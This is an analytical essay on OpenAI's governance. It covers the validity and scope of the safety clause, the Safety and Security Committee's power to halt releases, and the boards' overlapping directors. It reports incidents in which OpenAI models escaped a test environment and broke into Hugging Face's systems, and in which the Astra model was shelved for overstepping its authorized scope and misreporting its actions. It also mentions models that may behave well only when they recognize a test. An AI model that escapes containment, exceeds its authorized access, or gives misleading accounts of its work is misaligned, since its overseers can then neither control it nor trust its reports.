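Directors would still have many other reasons to release a model early. The release may itself benefit humanity, for example through faster medical research. A director could also argue that a delay would let less careful rivals take the lead, or that revenue pays for safety research. Although the clause excludes the stockholders' interest in getting richer, it does not clearly exclude the company's need for money to pursue its mission.

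Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that because neither entity's mission explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The old operating agreement stated the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed. OpenAI says the changed wording serves the same goal. The OpenAI Charter supports that claim by listing long-term safety among its principles, but OpenAI could easily have kept the word "safe" in the mission.

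The crisis of November 2023 showed how widely people can reasonably disagree about what a duty to the mission requires. After the nonprofit's board fired Altman, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

### Whether a certificate may exclude stockholders' interests

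It is not obvious that the safety clause is valid. The statute requires directors to balance three interests, while the clause forbids them to consider two of the three. (Besides stockholders, it excludes the interests of affected people, except insofar as they belong to humanity.)

The California Attorney General describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. That section puts the board in charge of a company's business, except where the corporation law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Lawyers use the exception mostly to move powers from the board to someone else. It is less clear whether the exception also allows a certificate to change what the board must consider.

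A second difficulty is that, under section 361, the PBC rules override general corporation law where they impose "additional or different requirements". Section 365(a) is such a requirement. Under it, the board "shall" balance, with no exception for certificates that provide otherwise. Delaware's legislature did write that exception into section 365(c), which covers when a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty. An opponent of the clause would argue that the legislature left the exception out of section 365(a) on purpose.

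That opponent could also cite *Drakes Landing* to argue that if a duty to consider only the price is inconsistent with balancing, a duty to consider only the mission seems inconsistent too. The comparison is imperfect, because judges created the rule about price, while the safety clause is part of the certificate under which every stockholder buys shares. The court was also not ruling on a clause like OpenAI's.

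The best defense of the clause is its own wording. The board is to consider only the mission after having "considered the appropriate balance", so the drafters seem to have presented the mission's priority as the result of balancing. Section 365(a) also concerns how the board manages the company's business and affairs, so one can read it as requiring balance across the company as a whole, not in each decision. On that reading, a company that puts the mission first on safety and weighs profit on everything else is balancing. A weakness of this defense is that the clause binds future boards, which might strike the balance differently.

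Corporate-law scholars have mostly assumed that the clause is valid. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, treat it as effective and write that it requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests on safety matters. Dorff and the other signatories of the May 2025 letter asked for an even broader clause. They cited section 102(b)(1), which allows a certificate to regulate directors' powers if the provision is "not contrary to the laws of this State". That condition again raises the question of whether such a clause conflicts with section 365(a).

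A Delaware court would probably uphold the clause because it is carefully worded, the state attorney general insisted on it, and investors can read it before they buy. If a court struck it down, the directors would go back to ordinary balancing. They could still put the mission first on safety, relying on the safe harbor, but would no longer have to. Investors would gain very little from such a ruling, and the mission would lose its only firm priority over profit.

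### Which decisions count as "safety and security"

The certificate applies the clause to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and the Delaware News (2025) summary adds "and its technology". Under the California memorandum, these issues include all actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee's members in that role, and of OpenAI Group's board on the same matters. The committee oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment", so the clause certainly applies there. The word "including" suggests that the clause covers more, but nobody has publicly said how much more. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its contract with the committee.

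Because of this definition, the committee can probably make the clause apply to a decision by acting on that decision. If the committee demands a safeguard that costs $500 million, OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider that cost when they respond. If the committee stays silent, the directors must decide for themselves whether they are facing a safety issue, and they may consider money only if they decide they are not.

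| Decision | Does the safety clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Delaying a model that tests show to be dangerous | Clearly yes |
| Choosing a cheaper design that is harder to monitor | Disputed, but probably yes |
| Features for teenagers | Disputed; yes for protections, probably no for the rest |
| A military contract | Disputed |
| Raising the price of ChatGPT | Clearly no |
| Selling advertising in ChatGPT | Clearly no for the decision to sell it; disputed for some ways of doing it |
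| Lobbying against a safety law | No on the usual reading |

Pricing is an easy case. A high price affects how widely people share in the benefits of AI, so pricing is relevant to the mission but not to safety, and the directors balance the mission against profit. The same is true of a decision to sell advertising. But advertising earns more when people spend more time in conversation, and if OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to keep lonely users talking, that would look like a safety issue.

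In a separate paragraph, the memorandum commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to "teens and others" from the development and deployment of AI. The better reading is that the drafters regarded these risks as part of "safety and security", even though they put them in a separate paragraph, because they include the risks of deploying models, which the committee oversees. The clause would then cover how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal 15-year-old, but not a tool for organizing homework. The question already matters for OpenAI, which introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida's attorney general sued it over harms to the state's residents.

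OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the contract. Whether to sell to the military at all seems to be a commercial and political question, since "security" in these documents most naturally means protecting models from theft and misuse, not national defense. What the military is allowed to do with a model is harder to separate from safety. For example, it would be hard to deny that a contract raised a safety issue if it allowed a model to select targets without human review.

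In September, Not For Private Gain relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, used a new technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If directors approved such a tradeoff to save money, they would be doing what the clause forbids. They could reply that researchers make hundreds of design choices that each have some effect on safety, and that a board can't treat them all as safety issues.

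Lobbying is the most awkward case. A company may harm its mission more by opposing a safety law to protect its revenue than by releasing one model too early. Not For Private Gain criticized the priority for the mission for not explicitly extending to lobbying. A lawyer could stretch the clause by arguing that a law about OpenAI's models is a safety issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise", but nothing suggests that OpenAI reads it that way.

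### Whether the clause would protect the mission after a listing

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The clause is valid and stays in the certificate after the listing.
2. The decisions that matter most for the mission are safety and security issues.
3. Those decisions reach the directors.
4. Directors who consider only the mission will choose the safer course.

If all four are true, public investors' demand for returns should not make OpenAI's AI less safe.

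The clause is probably valid, and the Foundation's approval right over Article III lets it keep the clause in place if it wants to.

Important decisions may not reach the board. The safety clause applies to directors, but employees make most safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety clause, partly because of this incident. The rating is fair as a warning, but employees may well have made these decisions without asking the directors, so the incident is not evidence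 that directors put profit ahead of the mission.

The clause can remove a bad motive, but directors who consider only the mission may still misjudge how to advance it. Fried and Reiter argue that the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 backfired, since Altman stayed and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing ventures. They call such a result "double trouble" because it endangers investors and undermines the mission.

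The most serious objection is that safety and security issues may not be the ones that matter most, because commercial decisions that the clause doesn't cover can create the safety problem that directors later face under it. Suppose that after listing, OpenAI Group commits to paying $100 billion for data centers and tells investors to expect revenue to double every year. The directors treat this as a financing decision, so they balance the mission against shareholders' interests. A year later, tests show that the next model is dangerous. The directors may now consider only the mission, but a long delay could lead to missed payments, a collapse in the share price and many employees leaving for less careful rivals. A director who cared only about humanity might therefore sincerely vote to release the model, and commercial pressure would have decided the matter without anyone violating the clause.

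The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* counts staff paid in shares among the causes of "amoral drift," in which companies with a social mission slide toward profit. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft during the 2023 crisis. A listing would let employees sell their shares easily and watch the price every day, so a safety delay would visibly cost them money.

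A defender of the clause could answer that directors should treat the data center commitment as a safety issue because it will limit their choices later. Fried and Reiter's reading gives this some support. They expect safety issues to be embedded in many AI projects, so directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. But if the clause covered every decision that eventually affected safety, directors would have almost nothing left to balance. The old operating agreement put the mission first on everything, while the new certificate uses narrower wording.

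The clause should therefore work best when a specific model is visibly dangerous and the company can afford to wait. It protects much less against the gradual build-up of debts, promises and expectations that makes waiting unaffordable. Directors choose how much weight to give the mission in the earlier decisions that lead to this build-up, so much depends on whom the Foundation appoints.

### The promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

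In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that nears AGI first. Keeping that promise would be extremely expensive for stockholders. OpenAI made it because its leaders feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

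The promise in OpenAI's Charter does not bind OpenAI Group because the Charter, despite its name, is a statement of principles on OpenAI's website, not the company's certificate of incorporation. A certificate limits what directors can lawfully do, and changing it normally takes a stockholder vote. OpenAI can rewrite the Charter at any time, or its directors can decide that the promise's conditions have not been met.

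The 2025 agreements give the Charter a little more weight than an ordinary web page. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish it and describes its contents as the principles the company "will use" to execute the mission. Delaware's summary is slightly stronger, listing the use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. An attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI deleted the Charter or openly repudiated it. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the terms are so vague. Almost every AI company calls itself safety-conscious, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values were sound.

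The safety clause might give the promise some indirect legal force. If OpenAI Group's directors treated the race to AGI as a safety issue, they would have to ignore what stockholders would lose if the company dropped out, and the Charter would be good evidence of what the mission requires. If they treated it as a question of business strategy, they would weigh those losses against other interests and could lawfully decide to keep competing. An agreement by one rival to stop competing with another would also invite antitrust scrutiny, which would give reluctant directors a defensible reason to refuse.

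The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but the company had said little publicly about how it regarded the commitment. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm it and explain what the company had done to prepare. A rival that reached AGI first could trigger the promise, and that possibility is no longer remote. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Investors in a listed OpenAI would have good reason to ask whether the company intends to keep the promise.

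## The committee that can stop a model release

OpenAI Group's directors apply the safety clause to their own decisions, and outsiders rarely learn how. The Foundation's second safeguard is its Safety and Security Committee, which can block a model's release even when the directors support it. The committee's powers appear broad, but OpenAI has not published the documents that define them, and there is little public evidence of how the committee uses them.

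### Who sits on the committee

The Delaware Department of Justice called the committee a "critical decision maker" and required it to stay with the nonprofit as a condition of the recapitalization. If it were a committee of OpenAI Group's board instead, its members would consider profit on most questions and have to disregard it on safety questions.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. The chair can still attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer.

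The ban on sitting on both boards applies only to the chair. According to OpenAI's announcement, the committee's other members included Altman when Kolter joined in August 2024, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee a month later. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman stayed on with Kolter, and all three are now also directors of OpenAI Group.

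The OpenAI Foundation announced the latest appointee, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on AI standards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

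Christiano is unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify so little of what the committee does that it is hard to hold it to the same standard.

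A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, objected that AI companies have captured much of the safety community and that Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak honestly about them. The concern is fair when applied to his public statements, since directors must keep board information confidential. But a committee member can vote to halt a release, which no outside critic can do.

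### Reviewing, approving and halting

Accounts of the committee differ on whether it reviews, approves or vetoes releases. If the committee does nothing, a release that needs its approval can't go ahead, but one that it can only veto can.

| Power | What the committee does | If it does nothing | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | Receives information and asks questions | The company goes ahead | A resolution of the Foundation's board from September 2024 |
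| Approving | Gives or withholds consent | The company has to wait | A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Halting (a veto) | Orders the company to stop or to add safeguards | The company goes ahead | Authority that the memorandum confirms |

The memorandum tasks the committee with "overseeing and reviewing" safety processes and practices, requires a contract that provides "an effective approval right", and confirms that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, the committee could hold back a model that passed every test if it suspected that the model had recognized the tests and behaved well because of them.

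The word "effective" makes the approval right unclear. It could mean that the company needs the committee's consent in practice, although no document formally requires it. The memorandum adds only that the right should be consistent with practice before the recapitalization. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, describes that practice. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations. The committee "provides oversight of these decisions", which sounds more like reviewing them than approving them.

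Other evidence suggests that the committee has more say. In court, Kolter spoke of a "final review" of models, and *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, states that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The accounts are compatible if executives decide first and the committee then makes the final decision, which is probably how it works for releases.

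### The unpublished documents

On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority by unanimous written consent, a resolution adopted without a meeting. Only the passage quoted in the memorandum is public. The contract containing the approval right is also unpublished, as is a support agreement that requires OpenAI Group to provide staff and other resources to the Foundation free of charge. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in place.

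California's attorney general gets to see the contract, and the Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum requires only that the attorney general receive amendments to the contract "promptly", which could be after they take effect. These provisions don't require the attorney general's consent for either kind of change.

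A listing could make some of this public. SEC rules generally require a company to file its material contracts with its registration statement, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that an agreement allowing a charity's committee to block its main products is immaterial. OpenAI might still be allowed to redact parts of it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the 2024 consent and confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

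### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

The power to halt a release does little to prevent damage that a model causes while OpenAI is still training or testing it. But the committee oversees development as well as deployment, which plainly includes training. The approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security "as described above", so the natural reading is that it covers training too.

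The committee's power to halt a training run is less certain. The memorandum's only example is halting a release, and "up to and including" implies that this is the most drastic measure available. A lawyer for the company could argue that shutting down a training run is more drastic and therefore outside the committee's power. The committee could reply that pausing a run for two weeks is milder than cancelling a finished product. The committee's reply seems stronger, but the unpublished contract may settle the point either way.

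Under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyberattack abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported a halt to training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic, which was also preparing to list, had just insisted it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI was willing to lose time to its closest rival.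 These accounts present the pauses as the company's decision, and it is not known whether the committee asked for them.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this requirement. If the framework required the committee to sign off on the documentation, the committee's position would become clearer because it would have a firm role in training.

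### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which he recalled two occasions when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for more data before the final review ended up delaying a model. Kolter also said there had been no pushback.

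The campaigners, who are not inclined to praise OpenAI, found this sworn testimony encouraging and rated the company compliant with the commitment on halting releases. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because they suggest the committee reads what it receives and the company waits for answers.

In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the committee. A week's wait for a missing test result would be routine, but a three-month delay to a flagship product would be a real exercise of power. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept.

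### Part-time members and no known staff

The members all serve part-time. Christiano, for example, is keeping his government post and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone on staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, largely for grantmaking, and had no chief executive.

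Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation is not set up to do. The description is still odd, because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

If the committee has no staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's board has not made staffing it a priority. Under the memorandum, if the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could also pay for its own experts. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and 20 specialists costing $1 million each would use 2% of that.

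The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on the company's safety teams, which have been unsettled. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in the same month OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### An outdated Preparedness Framework

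OpenAI assesses its models against a framework from April 2025. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it was 17 months old. According to Not For Private Gain, it still did not reflect the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group or the committee's power to halt a release.

A more serious gap is that the framework contains no specific safeguards for the most dangerous models, those at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI promised in August to update the framework, but it had not added these safeguards by 1 September, when it designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities. The campaigners complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need".

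The campaigners also suspect that OpenAI is moving toward a weaker standard. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Breaking that policy can cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation under California law, but the campaigners call it "watered-down". The older Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, while the new policy says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents together describe the company's practices. That reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI has abandoned the older framework, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company failed to keep it up to date.

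The committee's power to stop a release has never depended on the framework's thresholds, but an old framework makes that power harder to use. If there is no written standard for what counts as adequate protection for a Critical model, part-time directors have to work one out themselves while the company waits to launch.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the question of whether bad news reaches the committee in time. OpenAI employees noticed the first signs of trouble in May but did not understand their significance, and testing continued despite further warnings in June and early July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realized only then, about a week after the break-in, that its own models were responsible, according to a Reuters investigation that Not For Private Gain cites. OpenAI told the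 public on 21 July.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, so the committee knew about the incident by then. Nobody has said publicly whether it heard about the warnings in May, June or early July. It probably did not, since employees who thought a test could safely continue had little reason to alert a committee of outside directors. It would be worse if the committee had heard, because the testing continued anyway.

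The memorandum entitles the committee's chair to all the information that OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. The chair can also attend every board meeting. The weakness is that the chair has no right to hear about a problem that employees do not report to the directors.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. It told *Fortune* that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and that its expanded system escalates possible problems automatically. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues internally. Both changes should help executives learn of problems sooner, but they will help the committee only if someone passes the reports on. According to the TechCrunch report, Kolter had not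 commented publicly on the recent incidents as of early September, and OpenAI did not respond when asked for his view of its approach to safety.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from *The New York Times*.

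The decision was costly because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety, even as the company plans to go public.

Nothing public shows that the committee took part in the decision to withhold the model. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that no private company should be making such decisions alone, but did not mention the committee. The committee may have had an indirect influence, since executives who expect a refusal at the final review have a reason to withdraw a model first. But OpenAI Group does not need anyone's permission to keep its own product off the market, so the decision is not evidence that the committee requested a third delay.

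### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

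The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and says he made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he discussed this work with board members and top executives. Wang, who was authorized to access an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about Astra's design to the press.

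Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's findings. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, especially when the rule is changing.

There is no public evidence that the committee had any part in the dismissals. The researchers wrote to it because it oversees safety at OpenAI, and they did not accuse it of anything in their letter. Balesni referred to board members but did not say which ones.

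The dismissals could weaken the committee even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing all three researchers. A committee without its own staff learns about problems mainly from the company's employees, directly or through executives, and the researchers worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are right, the committee will hear about fewer problems.

Outside evaluators could partly make up for this. In September Altman promised them ongoing access much like an employee's, and the researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep that promise. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Even limited access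 would be valuable to the committee if the evaluators could report to it directly, because it would then have a source of information independent of the company's executives.

### A halt that the company resists

As far as the public record shows, the committee has never had to stop a release that executives were determined to make. If it halted a flagship model shortly before the listing, OpenAI Group's directors might sincerely believe the halt was a mistake and release the model anyway. The company would then presumably be breaking its contract with the Foundation, which could sue or replace the directors. But the Foundation's full board, not the committee, appoints and removes directors, and it would probably also decide whether to sue.

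The Foundation's board could also side with the company and end a halt, unless the unpublished contract prevents it. Under Delaware law, a board committee generally has only the authority that the board gives it, so the board could narrow the committee's powers or replace its members. It would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, though it is unclear whether replacing members would count as such a change. Most of the people voting would also be directors of OpenAI Group, and so would already have disagreed with the committee.

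OpenAI has had no public shareholders so far, so they cannot explain the committee's limitations. Its executives have paused training and shelved a model, apparently without the committee forcing them to, and Kolter says they accepted the committee's requests for delay. Even under these favorable conditions, the committee had no known staff and may well have learned of the Hugging Face incident only after the damage was done. It would be poorly prepared for a dispute in which executives resisted and the share price fell every day the model went unreleased. The Foundation could make the committee much better prepared before the listing by hiring experts for it and having incident reports sent directly to it.

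## Whether the two boards are independent of each other

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be on both sides of any disagreement between the two over a model release. OpenAI still describes its directors as independent, and in one sense nearly all of them are.

### What "independent" can mean

OpenAI calls directors independent if they do not work for the company. Only Altman lacks this independence from management. But someone who has never worked for OpenAI may still want it to earn more, for instance because they run a firm that does business with it. Directors without such ties are independent of the company's commercial interests. A director with neither a job at OpenAI nor ties to its business may still sit on both boards, and if most directors sit on both, the Foundation's board is not independent of the company's board.

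| Director | Background | Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | Director |
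| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director | Director |
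| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | Director | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and government adviser | Director | Observer without a vote |

Every director of OpenAI Group is also a director of the Foundation. Until Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the Group's board.

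### Two bank chiefs whose companies are customers

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called their appointment the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming. Vince also joined the audit committee, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026). As a former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, he is an obvious choice for that committee, but it is less clear why he should also help run the charity that is supposed to resist commercial pressure on the company. The OpenAI Foundation cited both men's philanthropic experience, which is relevant to its grants but barely relevant to its control of OpenAI Group.

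Both men's companies buy enough from OpenAI to be profiled as customers on its website, and Not For Private Gain warned of possible conflicts of interest. The conflict looks modest, because neither bank depends on OpenAI and customers want cheap, capable models rather than a high share price. But customers benefit when a new model comes out sooner.

The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Employees don't count as independent, and neither does anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides which relationships could do so. In its October 2025 list of directors, OpenAI described everyone but Altman as independent. If it treats the two newcomers, Vélez and Vince, the same way, eight of the nine company directors qualify. If those two didn't count, six would, which is still a majority. A strict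 board might also exclude Taylor and D'Angelo, whose companies build products on AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Only four directors would then qualify, one short of a majority.

Stock exchange rules would not settle the matter. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director who is an executive of a customer does not count as independent if the customer's yearly payments to the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of the customer's own revenue, whichever is greater. BNY takes in roughly $20 billion a year, so it could pay OpenAI up to about $400 million a year without disqualifying Vince. The listed company's board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company, which again leaves the judgment to the board.

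### What a director owes to each board

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". As directors of OpenAI Group, the same people must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests on most questions. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a person who is a director of both a parent company and its subsidiary owes undivided loyalty to each.

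The safety clause removes much of the conflict, because the company's directors, too, must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The two duties differ on everything else, such as advertising, borrowing, lobbying and the choice of chief executive.

Suppose a dual director named Lee persuades OpenAI Group's board to redesign ChatGPT's advertising. The change will bring in $3 billion a year but make the free version noticeably worse for people who cannot afford to pay. Lee argues that revenue should come first. Kolter thinks this betrays the mission to benefit all of humanity and proposes that the Foundation remove Lee from the company's board. Moss, another dual director, voted for the redesign and now has to vote on Lee's removal.

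Lee has probably broken no rule, since balancing lets a company director give revenue great weight. Moss could defend voting for the redesign on the same grounds. But when Moss votes on Lee's removal, Moss acts as a Foundation director and must decide whether someone else in Lee's seat would serve the mission better. The answer could be yes even if Lee acted lawfully. Moss may therefore have a duty to remove Lee for a decision that Moss supported, and the same reasoning would count against Moss.

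Moss could avoid this by concluding that Lee's experience helps the mission more than one bad decision harms it. That might be true, and a court would be very unlikely to question that judgment. Removing Lee from the company's board would require six votes if it takes a simple majority of the Foundation's 11 directors. Kolter and Christiano have two, so the other four must come from directors who sit with Lee on the company's board. Even then, Lee would remain a Foundation director unless the Foundation's board removed Lee from that seat too.

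The memorandum's remedy is annual training for dual directors on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so an employee of OpenAI Group helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee OpenAI Group. Training may help someone like Moss notice the conflict, but it will not make the vote easier. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when such conflicts have arisen and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. A separate lawyer would be a cheap improvement, because Moss could then get advice from someone who does not also advise the company.

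### The second Foundation-only director

OpenAI promised the attorneys general that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. By early September it had not named one, and the two directors it had added that year sat on both boards. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

Whether this kept the promise depends slightly on which version of the promise one reads. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy that. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases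 suggest an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board, but nobody did. OpenAI could answer that Christiano was a current director when the deadline arrived.

The substance of the promise seems to have been kept. An existing director moved into the role would have known the business from the inside but would also have voted for its past decisions, whereas Christiano had no such votes to defend. His arrival matters most on the Safety and Security Committee. If nobody else has joined or left, Foundation-only directors now hold two of its five seats instead of one of four, and need only one dual director's vote for a majority.

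Christiano has also shown that he will disagree with the company in public. In a November interview, he said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security is too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, up from the 4% he gave for loss of control when he joined. He said that he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared his view on pausing. The Foundation knew he would be independent, since its own announcement called him "an independent voice". But the other ten directors can outvote him, and he has no vote on the company's board.

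### The case for shared directors

OpenAI says the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, whereas a separate board would depend on what executives chose to tell it. OpenAI has had this problem before. Helen Toner, a director until the 2023 crisis, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Shared directors also make deadlock less likely when the company needs the Foundation's written approval, because they already understand the plan.

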